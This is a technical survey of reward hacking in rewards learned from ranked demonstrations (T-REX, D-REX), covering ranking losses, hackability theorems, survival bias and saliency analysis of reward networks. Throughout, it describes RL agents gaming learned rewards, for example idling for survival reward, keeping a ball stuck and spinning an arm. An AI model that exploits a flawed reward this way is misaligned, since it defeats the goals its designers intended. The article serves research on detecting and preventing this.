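# Reward hacking of rewards learned from ranked demonstrations

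## How a reward is learned from ranked demonstrations, and what it means to hack it

Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations is a technique for training an artificial agent on a task whose goal nobody has managed to write as a formula. Someone ranks recorded attempts at the task from worst to best. A neural network learns to give higher total scores to the better attempts, and an agent then practises the task with the network's output as its score. Some agents trained this way have performed far better than every recorded attempt, but others have increased the network's output while getting worse at the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

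### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. One run through the environment is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ, just below 1, that makes each later reward count slightly less. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy by trial and error to increase J(π). Much of the research on learned rewards uses Atari video games, where the state is the screen, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is points.

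Few tasks outside games come with a built-in score. Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. If the demonstrator performs poorly, a reward that makes that behaviour optimal will train an agent to perform poorly too.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) proposed fitting the ranking instead. Its algorithm, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), learns a reward that scores higher-ranked demonstrations above lower-ranked ones, and none of the demonstrations has to be good. Suppose the demonstrations are three games of Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and they clear 5, 10 and 15 bricks. A reward that gives one point per brick fits that order. It also scores a game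 with 40 bricks cleared above all three, so an agent trained on it earns more reward for clearing more than 15. Using the learned reward on behaviour better than, or unlike, the demonstrations is called extrapolation, and T-REX depends on it to train agents that outperform the demonstrations.

Ranking also rules out some trivial rewards. Brown and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal. A single strict preference between two demonstrations excludes that reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, a full set of comparisons leaves fewer candidate rewards than optimal demonstrations do. This is because comparisons also rank the poor attempts against each other.

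When is an agent certain to beat its demonstrator? Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, derived a sufficient condition, again for weighted sums of features:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the gap, in true reward, between the best possible policy and the average demonstration. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour departs from the best policy's, and ‖ε‖∞ is the learned reward's largest error on any state. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 200 times that largest error, so an error of 0.01 raises the required gap by two points of return. A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet because it widens the gap on the left. The condition is demanding because the largest error is taken over all states,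 including those that no demonstration visited and about which the ranking supplies no data. An agent may still beat its demonstrator without meeting the condition. The same paper introduced D-REX, a variant that makes its own ranking by adding increasing amounts of noise to an imitation of the demonstrator.

### The T-REX procedure

For the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 games for each of eight titles. They saved copies of an agent at intervals during its training and had each copy play one full game. They ranked the 12 recordings by final score and gave the learner only the order. Twelve recordings yield 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, which is very little supervision. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of them collected while the agent trained.

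Since 66 labels are too few to train a network on images, T-REX cuts the games into snippets. For seven of the eight titles, it draws 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. Each pair has one snippet from a worse game and one from a better game, and is labeled in the same order as those games. Enduro, a racing game, needed whole games, which the researchers shortened by dropping frames. Some of the snippet labels are wrong, because a bad game can contain a few good seconds. T-REX never takes the better game's snippet from an earlier moment than the worse game's, which reduces such errors but introduces a bias of its own.

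The reward network takes a stack of four consecutive frames, on which the researchers had blanked out the score and the lives counter, and puts out one number, r̂(s). Adding these numbers over a snippet gives the snippet's total. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts the totals of two snippets A and B into a probability that B is the better one:

$$P(A \prec B) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in B} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in A} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in B} \hat r(s)}$$

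Say A totals 5 and B totals 7. Then P = e⁷ / (e⁵ + e⁷) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the same formula on short video clips and compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates each player's chance of winning.

Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label, summed over all pairs:

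$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{A \prec B} \log P(A \prec B)$$

If B came from the better game, the pair above adds −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13 to the loss. If A did, it adds −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.13, and the optimizer adjusts the network's weights to raise A's total and lower B's. Training the reward ends after 30,000 such steps. It is ordinary classification and doesn't require playing the game.

The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. Adding 3 to the score of every frame stack therefore leaves every probability unchanged, as long as the two snippets are equally long. This means the comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned reward before using it. They also assumed that a human rater answers at random 10% of the time. That assumption would lower the 0.88 probability to 0.84, and it limits how much one mistaken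 label can affect the network. The T-REX loss does not account for random answers.

In the last stage, the researchers freeze the network and train a policy for 50 million frames with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent's reward comes only from the network's output, not from the game's own points. A sigmoid function maps each output to a value between 0 and 1, so the reward is never negative.

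Because the reward is frozen, no new comparisons correct it when the improving policy reaches states that the demonstrations lack. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) lists this shift as a weakness of both T-REX and D-REX. Ibarz and colleagues, whose usual method keeps collecting comparisons during training, found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. *TROFI* (2025) still uses the T-REX loss to add rewards to a stored dataset, from which an agent then learns offline.

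The agent's average score beat the best demonstration's score in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, the agent averaged 221 points in the best of three training runs, while the best demonstration scored 32.

### Reward hacking and reward misidentification

Reward hacking here means behaviour that earns a high learned reward but does badly on the true reward, the quantity the ranking reflects. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking in general into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the agent exploits a bug in the environment, with a fuzzy boundary between them. With rewards learned from rankings, the problem is mostly a flawed reward signal.

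Two formal definitions set very different standards for "doing badly". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, though the true values are 1 and 2. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no choice of rooms reverses the order. But the paper proves that once all randomized policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they order every policy identically or one of them is constant. By that standard practically every learned reward is hackable, so the definition does not help distinguish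 dangerous rewards from serviceable ones.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. The stand-in reward must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimizing the stand-in yields less true reward than the base policy earned. This excludes trivial cases, such as maximizing the opposite of the true reward, as well as agents that merely end up mediocre. For ranked demonstrations, the natural baseline is the demonstrations. If a learned reward tracks quality across them but an agent trained on it performs worse than the demonstrations, most people would accept that the reward has been hacked. The definition doesn't fit this setting perfectly, because it requires the rewards to correlate at individual steps, while the ranking loss constrains only total reward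 over snippets.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward misidentification" for a fault in the learned reward, which predicts held-out preferences well but produces a poor policy when an agent optimizes it. The typical cause is a spurious correlate, a feature that correlates with the true reward in the demonstrations but does not cause it. Held-out accuracy, the usual check in machine learning, cannot detect this fault because the held-out comparisons come from the same sort of behaviour as the training data and contain the same correlation.

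### Three causes of a bad policy

T-REX scored zero on Hero, a maze game, which Brown and colleagues attribute to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. These are two different explanations, and the score is consistent with both. The learned reward could have been wrong, or it could have been good enough but reinforcement learning failed to find a policy that scored well on it.

Wrong labels are a third possibility. Brown and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, compare the recordings in pairs. For Enduro, the majority label matched the true order in only 58.6% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The agent trained on those labels averaged 0.03 points, compared with 586.8 for the agent trained on the true ranking. Yet for Beam Rider, where the labels were only 63.0% accurate, the agent did slightly better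 than with the true ranking (3,457 points against 3,336), so label accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict the agent's score. Wrong labels harm the policy by making the learned reward wrong, so the way to check whether they are the cause is to fit the reward again on correct labels and see whether the policy recovers.

To tell a wrong reward from failed training, Tien and colleagues check whether the learned reward ranks the bad policy above a good one. They train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then score both policies on both rewards. In Reacher, one of their tasks, a simulated arm has to touch a target. The learned reward predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly, and the two policies scored as follows.

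| Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |

The first policy folds the arm and spins it. The learned reward is much higher for this than for reaching the target, so the reinforcement learning worked and the error is in the reward. These two policies are also the kind of pair that the definition by Skalse and colleagues requires.

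If the second policy had scored higher on the learned reward, the fault would lie with the training, which failed to find that higher-scoring policy. The learned reward could still be hackable, because a stronger optimizer might find a third policy with a higher learned reward and a lower true reward than either. The test also requires a policy already known to be good. If there is no true reward to train one on, a skilled human's play can be used instead.

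### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct way to study a learned reward is to look inside the network. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, recommend starting with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most change the output when altered, and then using hand-made inputs to test guesses about what the network responds to. Inspection can reveal reliance on a spurious correlate before anyone trains an agent, but it cannot predict whether that flaw will make the agent perform worse. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, the network had learned the wrong rule, yet policies trained on it did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

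Training runs show whether harm occurs, but their results can be ambiguous, as Hero illustrates. They can also make a bad reward look good. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the worst outcome. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that rewards learned alongside a policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch, and they call for more tests by retraining. T-REX always trains a fresh agent on a finished reward, so each of its training runs is effectively such a test.

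A quicker check is to write a policy by hand that ought to score badly, such as a no-op policy that always does nothing, and score it with the learned reward. A high score proves that the reward is wrong about that behaviour, since the test involves no reinforcement learning that could explain the result. It doesn't show whether an agent would ever learn the behaviour in training.

Controlled experiments with a known true reward can settle the most questions, because the experimenter can run the two-policy test and change one factor at a time, such as label noise or the number of irrelevant input features. But these experiments are less realistic. In those by Tien and colleagues, the tasks are simulations and the preference labels come from a formula.

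## Why a correct ranking leaves the reward undetermined

Many different reward functions rank the same demonstrations correctly, and some of them favour behaviour that the designer would reject. Two features are enough to show this. In a simplified version of Breakout, a learner is given three games, described only by the number of bricks hit and the number of steps survived, and fits a reward of the form a × bricks + b × steps. The true reward is the number of bricks hit, so the correct weights are a = 1 and b = 0.

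| Game | Bricks | Steps | a = 1, b = 0 (true) | a = −1, b = 1 | a = −4, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst demonstration | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Middle demonstration | 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Best demonstration | 6 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The three demonstrations earn 2(a + 5b), 4(a + 5b) and 6(a + 5b), so every pair with a + 5b above zero ranks them correctly. One such pair is a = −1 and b = 1, which rewards every step and penalizes every brick. If a player can survive for 100 steps by doing nothing, it earns 100, while the best demonstration earns 24.

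With a = −4 and b = 1, the totals for the demonstrations are 2, 4 and 6, the same as their true scores. The training loss is therefore the same as for the true reward. Even a learner given the scores, which carry more information than a ranking, could not distinguish the two rewards. In all three games the player hit one brick every five steps, so the data contain no evidence about which of the two features matters.

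Ranking one extra run can rule out most of the remaining rewards. Suppose someone adds the do-nothing game and ranks it last. Its total, 100b, must be lower than the worst demonstration's 2a + 10b, which means b < a/45. The original ranking already requires b > −a/5. Both conditions can hold only if a is positive, so hitting bricks must earn a positive reward. The three original games allowed a 180-degree range of directions for (a, b) in the plane. Adding the do-nothing game cuts that range to about 12.6 degrees, or 7% of the original.

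The remaining 7% still contains bad rewards. The pair a = 50, b = 1 satisfies both conditions, yet it gives 1,000 to a player who stands still for 1,000 steps and only 330 to the best demonstration. The idle run limits the reward for each step survived, but even a small reward per step adds up to a large total in a long enough game.

### Whether more comparisons help

Brown and colleagues accept that a learned reward could overfit the ranking, but they found that T-REX extrapolated well in most of their tests. They suggest this is due to the "powerful regularizing effect of having many pairwise ranking constraints". A regularizer steers training away from solutions that fit the data only by accident.

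Each comparison rules out the half of the (a, b) plane in which the better game would get the lower total. More comparisons narrow the choice further only if they rule out different halves. Suppose there are 12 games instead of three, and the player still hits one brick every five steps in each. All 66 pairs then give the same condition, a + 5b > 0, which a = −1, b = 1 satisfies.

A theorem in the D-REX paper seems to support the more hopeful view. It shows that ambiguity shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, with k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons reducing it by x%. By that formula, about four comparisons would match the single idle run above. But the theorem assumes constraints drawn at random, which the paper calls infeasible in practice. D-REX instead adds noise to a policy to get varied runs. In many games a noisier player will both score less and die sooner, so noise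 may well preserve the correlation between score and survival.

In real demonstrations, bricks cleared and steps played rarely rise together perfectly, which helps somewhat. Suppose a fourth game clears 7 bricks in 28 steps and ranks first. Comparing it with the game of 6 bricks in 30 steps gives a − 2b > 0, and this one exception, together with the earlier condition, forces a to be positive. The size of a is still undetermined, though. With a = 5 and b = 2, the new best game earns 91, while doing nothing for 100 steps earns 200.

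More generally, if the better game has p more bricks and q fewer steps, the comparison requires b < (p/q) × a. Pushing b close to zero requires pairs in which the worse game lasted much longer and scored only slightly less. The T-REX demonstrations came from saved copies of a steadily improving agent, which may seldom produce such pairs in games where better players also last longer. Brown and colleagues report a similar failure in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Their reply therefore depends on demonstrations that vary in many independent ways, and it fails if the same feature correlates with performance across all of them.

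### Two biases in the T-REX procedure

For most games, T-REX compares snippets of equal length rather than whole games, so the b × steps term in the bricks-and-steps example is the same for both snippets and cancels. Two other parts of the procedure can still bring back the survival correlate. The two arguments below are derived from the published procedure, not from experiments, and they don't show how large either effect is in any particular game.

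The first concerns the reward's zero point, which equal-length comparisons leave open. Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless when all games last equally long. When a game can end early, the constant determines whether staying alive is worth anything. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a grid world where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is the shortest route. If the agent gains 1 point per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, yet the preferences between equal-length segments are identical. The researchers saw catastrophic results from this in their own grid worlds, with both human and artificial preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the same cause as a suspected reason for poor results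 in some of its experiments.

T-REX then passes the network's output x through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is always above zero. A finished game gives no more reward, so every step the agent survives adds to its total, however badly it plays. The amount added depends on the constant that the comparisons leave open. Suppose the network outputs 2 for a step of good play and −2 for an idle step. The agent can either play well for 30 steps and die, or idle for 300 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two options compare as follows.

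| Constant added to every output | One good step | One idle step | 30 good steps | 300 idle steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 22.9 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 25.9 | 69.5 |

Both versions fit the ranking equally well. An agent trained on the first prefers to play, while one trained on the second prefers to idle. Which version training produces may depend on details unrelated to the task, such as the network's initial weights.

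*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the same bias in adversarial imitation learning, where a network learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's and the agent earns reward for steps that pass as the expert's. One common version of this reward is never negative. In the paper's three-state example, the expert reaches a goal in two steps, but an agent can also step back once and reach it in four. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns more only if the reward for its first step is less than about 2% of the reward for its last. With a fully trained network, that figure would be about 63%, so going in a loop earns more. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias. The opposite, termination bias, arises when the reward is always negative and the agent tries to end the episode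 quickly.

Kostrikov and colleagues warn that a reinforcement learning algorithm can often solve a task with any strictly positive reward, so a good Atari score is weak evidence that the learned reward is good. In Breakout, for example, a player who wants to keep the ball in play has to hit it back, and that breaks bricks.

Some design choices can avoid the bias. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero and hid game endings and lost lives from their Atari agents, so that play looked like one continuous episode. T-REX used no sigmoid on its simulated robots. In Enduro, it compared whole games, and differences in their length can give some information about the constant.

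The second bias comes from the order of the snippets. T-REX first draws a snippet from the worse game, starting at some time t_A, and then one of the same length L from the better game, starting at a time t_B that is never earlier. Imagine that the screen contains some sign of elapsed time and that the network learns to pay c × t at time t, for a small positive c. The better game's snippet then leads by

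$$\sum_{B} c\,t - \sum_{A} c\,t = c\,L\,(t_B - t_A) \ge 0.$$

With 50 observations per snippet, a start 100 observations later and c = 0.001, the better snippet leads by 5, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct label a probability of 0.993. The network has predicted the label without learning anything about good play. If both games are equally long and the starting times are uniformly random, the better snippet starts a quarter of a game later on average. Elapsed time would predict the labels even if someone had ranked the games by tossing a coin. Testing on held-out snippets would not reveal the problem if the experimenter draws them by the same rule.

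Brown and colleagues chose this rule because it worked better than random pairing. One likely reason, they write, is that it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress. This helps when later moments in a game show more progress, as in Breakout, where gaps open in the wall as play goes on. In a game where the clock runs regardless of what the player does, the same rule trains the network to reward waiting.

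### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Some of this ambiguity comes from having too few comparisons, or the wrong kind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what infinite data would determine. If a person compares every possible pair of trajectory fragments many times, and makes mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This result requires the mistakes, because their frequency depends on how far apart two returns are. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment also fixes the zero point.

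Without noise, the comparisons show only the order of the returns, so error-free labels are less informative than labels with this particular kind of error. T-REX meets neither assumption, because it compares only snippets of equal length and its labels always follow the order of the games' final scores. Some snippet labels are wrong, but these errors come from cutting the games into snippets and don't follow the formula.

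When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them correctly is not enough to determine the best action. In another example by Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 and winning 11. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the win is worth only 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe action. The ranking is the same in both cases, with winning first, the safe outcome second and losing last. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for language models: no algorithm that uses only such ordinal comparisons can always select the model people prefer most. This worst-case theorem shows that every algorithm fails for some set of models and preferences, but it doesn't establish how common those cases are.

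The failure can occur even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly, for a reward of −3, or take a detour of two steps with a reward of −1 each. The detour is better because its total is −2. Now suppose the learned reward gives each detour step −2 instead. It still ranks every single step correctly, since −2 is better than −3, but the agent now leaves directly because the detour totals −4. Knox and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a reward can have the lowest possible training loss on every pair of segments of a fixed length and still lead to the wrong policy.

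They instead propose assuming that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Unlimited preferences of this kind identify the best policies. But the person must recognize which decisions are good, and a ranking by final score does not supply those judgments.

### When two rewards can never disagree

The hackability theorem by Skalse and colleagues generalizes the bricks-and-steps problem. It assumes finite numbers of states and actions. It holds on any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all slight changes to its action probabilities, even if the set doesn't include every randomized policy.

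The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy visits that state and action. Policies of equal value therefore lie on parallel hyperplanes in the space of visit counts. If the hyperplanes for two rewards are not parallel to each other, some small change in visit counts raises one value and lowers the other, and an open set of policies always contains one that makes that change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general proof that compares the slopes of the two value functions and covers errors in an agent's model of its environment as well as errors in its reward.

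The theorem still applies when training works well, because the set of policies whose learned reward is within a fixed margin of the maximum contains an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains one.

For any finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has another that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, yet never reverses its order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small gap in this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The three demonstrations above, described by bricks and steps, do lie on one line, so any reward built from these two features gives them the correct order, the reverse order or a tie.

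Each of the 12 ranked demonstrations is a recorded game played by a different saved policy. If each game is typical of its policy, a reward that ranks the games correctly is unhackable relative to those 12 policies. But reinforcement learning then searches a continuous range of policies, where a correct ranking of the 12 games doesn't guarantee that the reward is unhackable.

The theorem treats all disagreements alike, however small, which the paper acknowledges as a weakness. In the example, a reward with a = 1 and b = 0.001 is hackable because an agent could give up a hundredth of a brick, on average, for 20 more steps, a loss few designers would mind. The paper suggests that later work could ignore disagreements below some threshold, and it stresses that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. It still concludes that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", and recommends training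 policies on them only in a controlled setting and testing the result before use. The advice to test is sound however hackability is defined, but the claim that learned rewards cannot be safely optimized depends on a definition that counts losses as small as a hundredth of a brick.

### Small average errors and correlated rewards

A reward can be almost perfect on average and still produce a useless policy. Suppose hitting a brick is worth 1, and the players in the demonstrations hit one on one step in five. On one step in 10,000, the ball gets stuck where it can't hit anything. The learned reward is 5 on those steps, where the true reward is 0, and is correct on all others. Its average error is only 0.0005 per step, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.99. An agent that learns to keep the ball stuck gets a learned reward of 5 per step, compared with about 0.2 for the demonstrators,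 and never hits a brick. This is why the D-REX condition for beating a demonstrator uses the largest error on any state.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that shows how far a policy can move before such errors matter. Let r be the correlation between the true and the learned reward over the steps of a base policy. For each of the two rewards, let G be the new policy's gain over the base policy in average reward per step, with later steps discounted. Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward over the base policy's steps. Then

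$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{G_{\text{learned}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The χ² term measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it takes each action in each state. It equals the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's steps, minus 1. The bound follows from rescaling both rewards and splitting the learned one into r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder averages zero under the base policy, so the new policy can gain from it only by changing these frequencies. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits that gain to the square-root term.

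With the stuck ball, the new policy spends all its time in a state that the base policy visited once in 10,000 steps, so χ² is 9,999. The learned reward rises by 11.9 standard deviations, but the square-root term is 12.4. The shift is so large that, even with a correlation of 0.99, the bound allows true reward to fall by 0.5 standard deviations, which is the actual loss.

The theorem also requires that the new policy only do things the base policy sometimes does. If the agent reaches a screen that no demonstration could have reached, the bound doesn't apply.

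For rewards learned from rankings, the bound also relies, like the definition, on correlation at individual steps, which a correct ranking does not guarantee. With a = −1 and b = 1, the learned reward is 0 for a step that hits a brick and 1 for any other step. The true reward is 1 for a step that hits a brick and 0 for any other, so the correlation is exactly −1 even though the demonstrations are ranked perfectly. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, this learned reward isn't a proxy and an agent that idles to collect it isn't hacking, though most people would want a definition that covers this case.

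They therefore recommend subtracting a penalty that grows with χ². In a traffic simulation where the agent was rewarded for average speed, training without a penalty cut the true reward from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands), because the agent's cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway moving. With the penalty, the true reward rose to −1.15, but this was the result for the best of several penalty strengths, and picking the best one requires knowing the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) more cautiously trains the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

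T-REX has no such penalty. Adding one would work against the purpose of learning from ranked demonstrations, which is to train agents that play unlike the demonstrators. The T-REX agent that far outscored the best Breakout demonstration probably played very differently from the recorded games, and a penalty strong enough to prevent the stuck ball might have prevented that improvement too.

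## What reward networks look at on the screen, and what masking does

Many rewards fit the same ranking, so researchers can't tell from the ranking alone which one a network has learned. To find out, they use saliency maps and hand-made inputs, because the network has too many weights to read one by one.

### Ways to inspect a reward network

Michaud and colleagues used two kinds of saliency map. Gradient saliency calculates how fast the output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Occlusion blurs or covers one small region at a time and measures how much the output changes. If a network's reward for a Breakout frame drops from 0.8 to 0.3 when the area around the ball is blurred, that area gets a score of 0.5. Repeating this across the screen produces a heat map. Gradients suit small images in which single pixels matter, while occlusion is better for Atari, where objects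 cover many pixels and changing one may have no effect.

Both kinds of map show which parts of the screen affect the network's output, but not how. A bright patch over the score display could mean that the network rewards a high score, a changing score or one particular digit. Telling these apart requires testing the network on hand-made screens (counterfactual inputs), which may never occur in play.

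### A network that rewards the absence of a goal

The clearest use of hand-made inputs is in a grid world of 11 × 11 grey pixels. A goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for moving onto it and 0 otherwise. The reward network receives the images before and after each move. It should need both, because the agent covers the goal when it moves onto it, so only the earlier image shows where the goal was.

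The gradient map showed that the network responded almost entirely to the later image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a simpler rule, which gives 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. In normal play this rule is always right. They tested the guess with three artificial moves:

| Hand-made input | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
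| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | Negative |

They then put the network in a world that always has two goals. Its output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so its outputs were always wrong. Policies trained on it still did well, probably because reaching a goal still earned the most reward from the network. The paper describes how adding an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it would make such policies fail. The network would reward touching the object, but the true return would be 0.

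### The score in Seaquest and the ball in Breakout

Michaud and colleagues trained each network by regression to predict the true reward that the game gave at each step of an expert policy's play. These labels provide much more information than rankings would, so one might expect the networks to learn the right features more easily.

In Breakout, the occlusion maps were usually brightest around the ball, which helps predict whether a brick is about to break. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, they were brightest at the score display. The maps differ because the games update the displayed score at different times. Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting a change in the score pixels, without recognizing any digits. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help with the prediction.

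When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. They also trained policies for 10 million steps on the true reward and on the learned one, with and without the score on the screen. The true returns were as follows.

| Game and screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
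| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The noisy Seaquest reward still trained a policy that scored 540, 24% less than with the score shown. The noise may not have caused this drop, because returns also fell by 37% in Breakout, where the reward hadn't changed, and by 47% in Seaquest for the policy trained on the true reward. The paper gives no error bars for these returns, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, the experiment shows that a learned reward can train a policy even when the network's most salient feature is hidden.

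### What T-REX hid from its networks

A network trained on rankings could exploit a score display in a different way. It compares whole snippets, and a snippet from a better game will often show a higher score in every frame, especially as T-REX never takes the better game's snippet from an earlier point than the worse game's. Breakout's one-step delay would not prevent this. Brown and colleagues worried that a network might rely only on the score and learn something as crude as counting its digits, so they masked the score and the number of lives in all eight games, and other displays in four of them.

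| Game | Also masked |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Sector number and number of enemy ships left |
| Enduro | Lower half of the dashboard, to hide the car's position in the race |
| Seaquest | Number of divers found and oxygen meter |
| Hero | Power level and inventory |
| Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders | Nothing else |

Christiano and colleagues had already blacked out the score in all seven of their Atari games, along with the enemy ship count in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. They wanted to test whether a network could infer the reward from what happens in the game, which a visible score would make trivial.

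These masks were a precaution. All of T-REX's published runs use them, so the runs don't show a case where a ranked reward depends on the on-screen score. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which extends T-REX to a posterior over rewards, follows the same masking advice. No published experiment appears to train the same ranked Atari reward with and without masks and compare the resulting agents.

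The unmasked agents might not do worse. Unlike a spurious correlate such as survival time, the score counter rises in a normal game only when the agent scores. But no Breakout demonstration scored above about 30, so a network that relied on the counter might misjudge a display of 221, having had no similar examples to learn from. If it rewarded every frame that showed a high score, it would also keep rewarding an agent that had stopped scoring and was merely staying alive. The stronger reason for the masks is that success based on the score display would be little evidence that the method works on tasks without one.

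### What the ranked networks responded to

Brown and colleagues made occlusion maps for all eight games. They moved a 3 × 3 patch of the background colour across each of the four frames in a stack and recorded the absolute change in predicted reward. They did this for the stacks with the highest and lowest predicted reward in a set of games that included play better than the demonstrations.

In Breakout, the learned reward was highest for a screen with many bricks gone and the ball on its way to another. The network responded most to the remaining bricks and less to the ball and paddle. Michaud and colleagues' regression network responded mostly to the ball, and the difference in training may explain why. Predicting the reward of a single step requires knowing where the ball is, but telling a good game from a bad one only requires seeing how much of the wall is gone. The wall therefore still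 indicated the score when the scoreboard was masked. The two studies also used different occlusion methods. A patch of background colour over a brick looks like a hole in the wall, so it may produce a larger response than a blur would.

Several other maps look reasonable. The Beam Rider network responded to enemy ships and the player's shot, the Pong network to the ball, and the Seaquest network to nearby enemies and the submarine. But the researchers could not easily interpret the highest-reward screen in Hero, where T-REX scored zero, or the network's focus on particular stairs in Q*bert.

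In Enduro, the network responded to the odometer in both the highest- and lowest-reward screens, despite the mask over the lower dashboard. Players earn points by overtaking cars. Distance driven tends to rise with overtaking, but it also rises with time on the road, so the odometer could be a spurious correlate that the mask missed. If the network did rely on the odometer, this did limited damage, since the agent still scored about seven times as much as the best demonstration.

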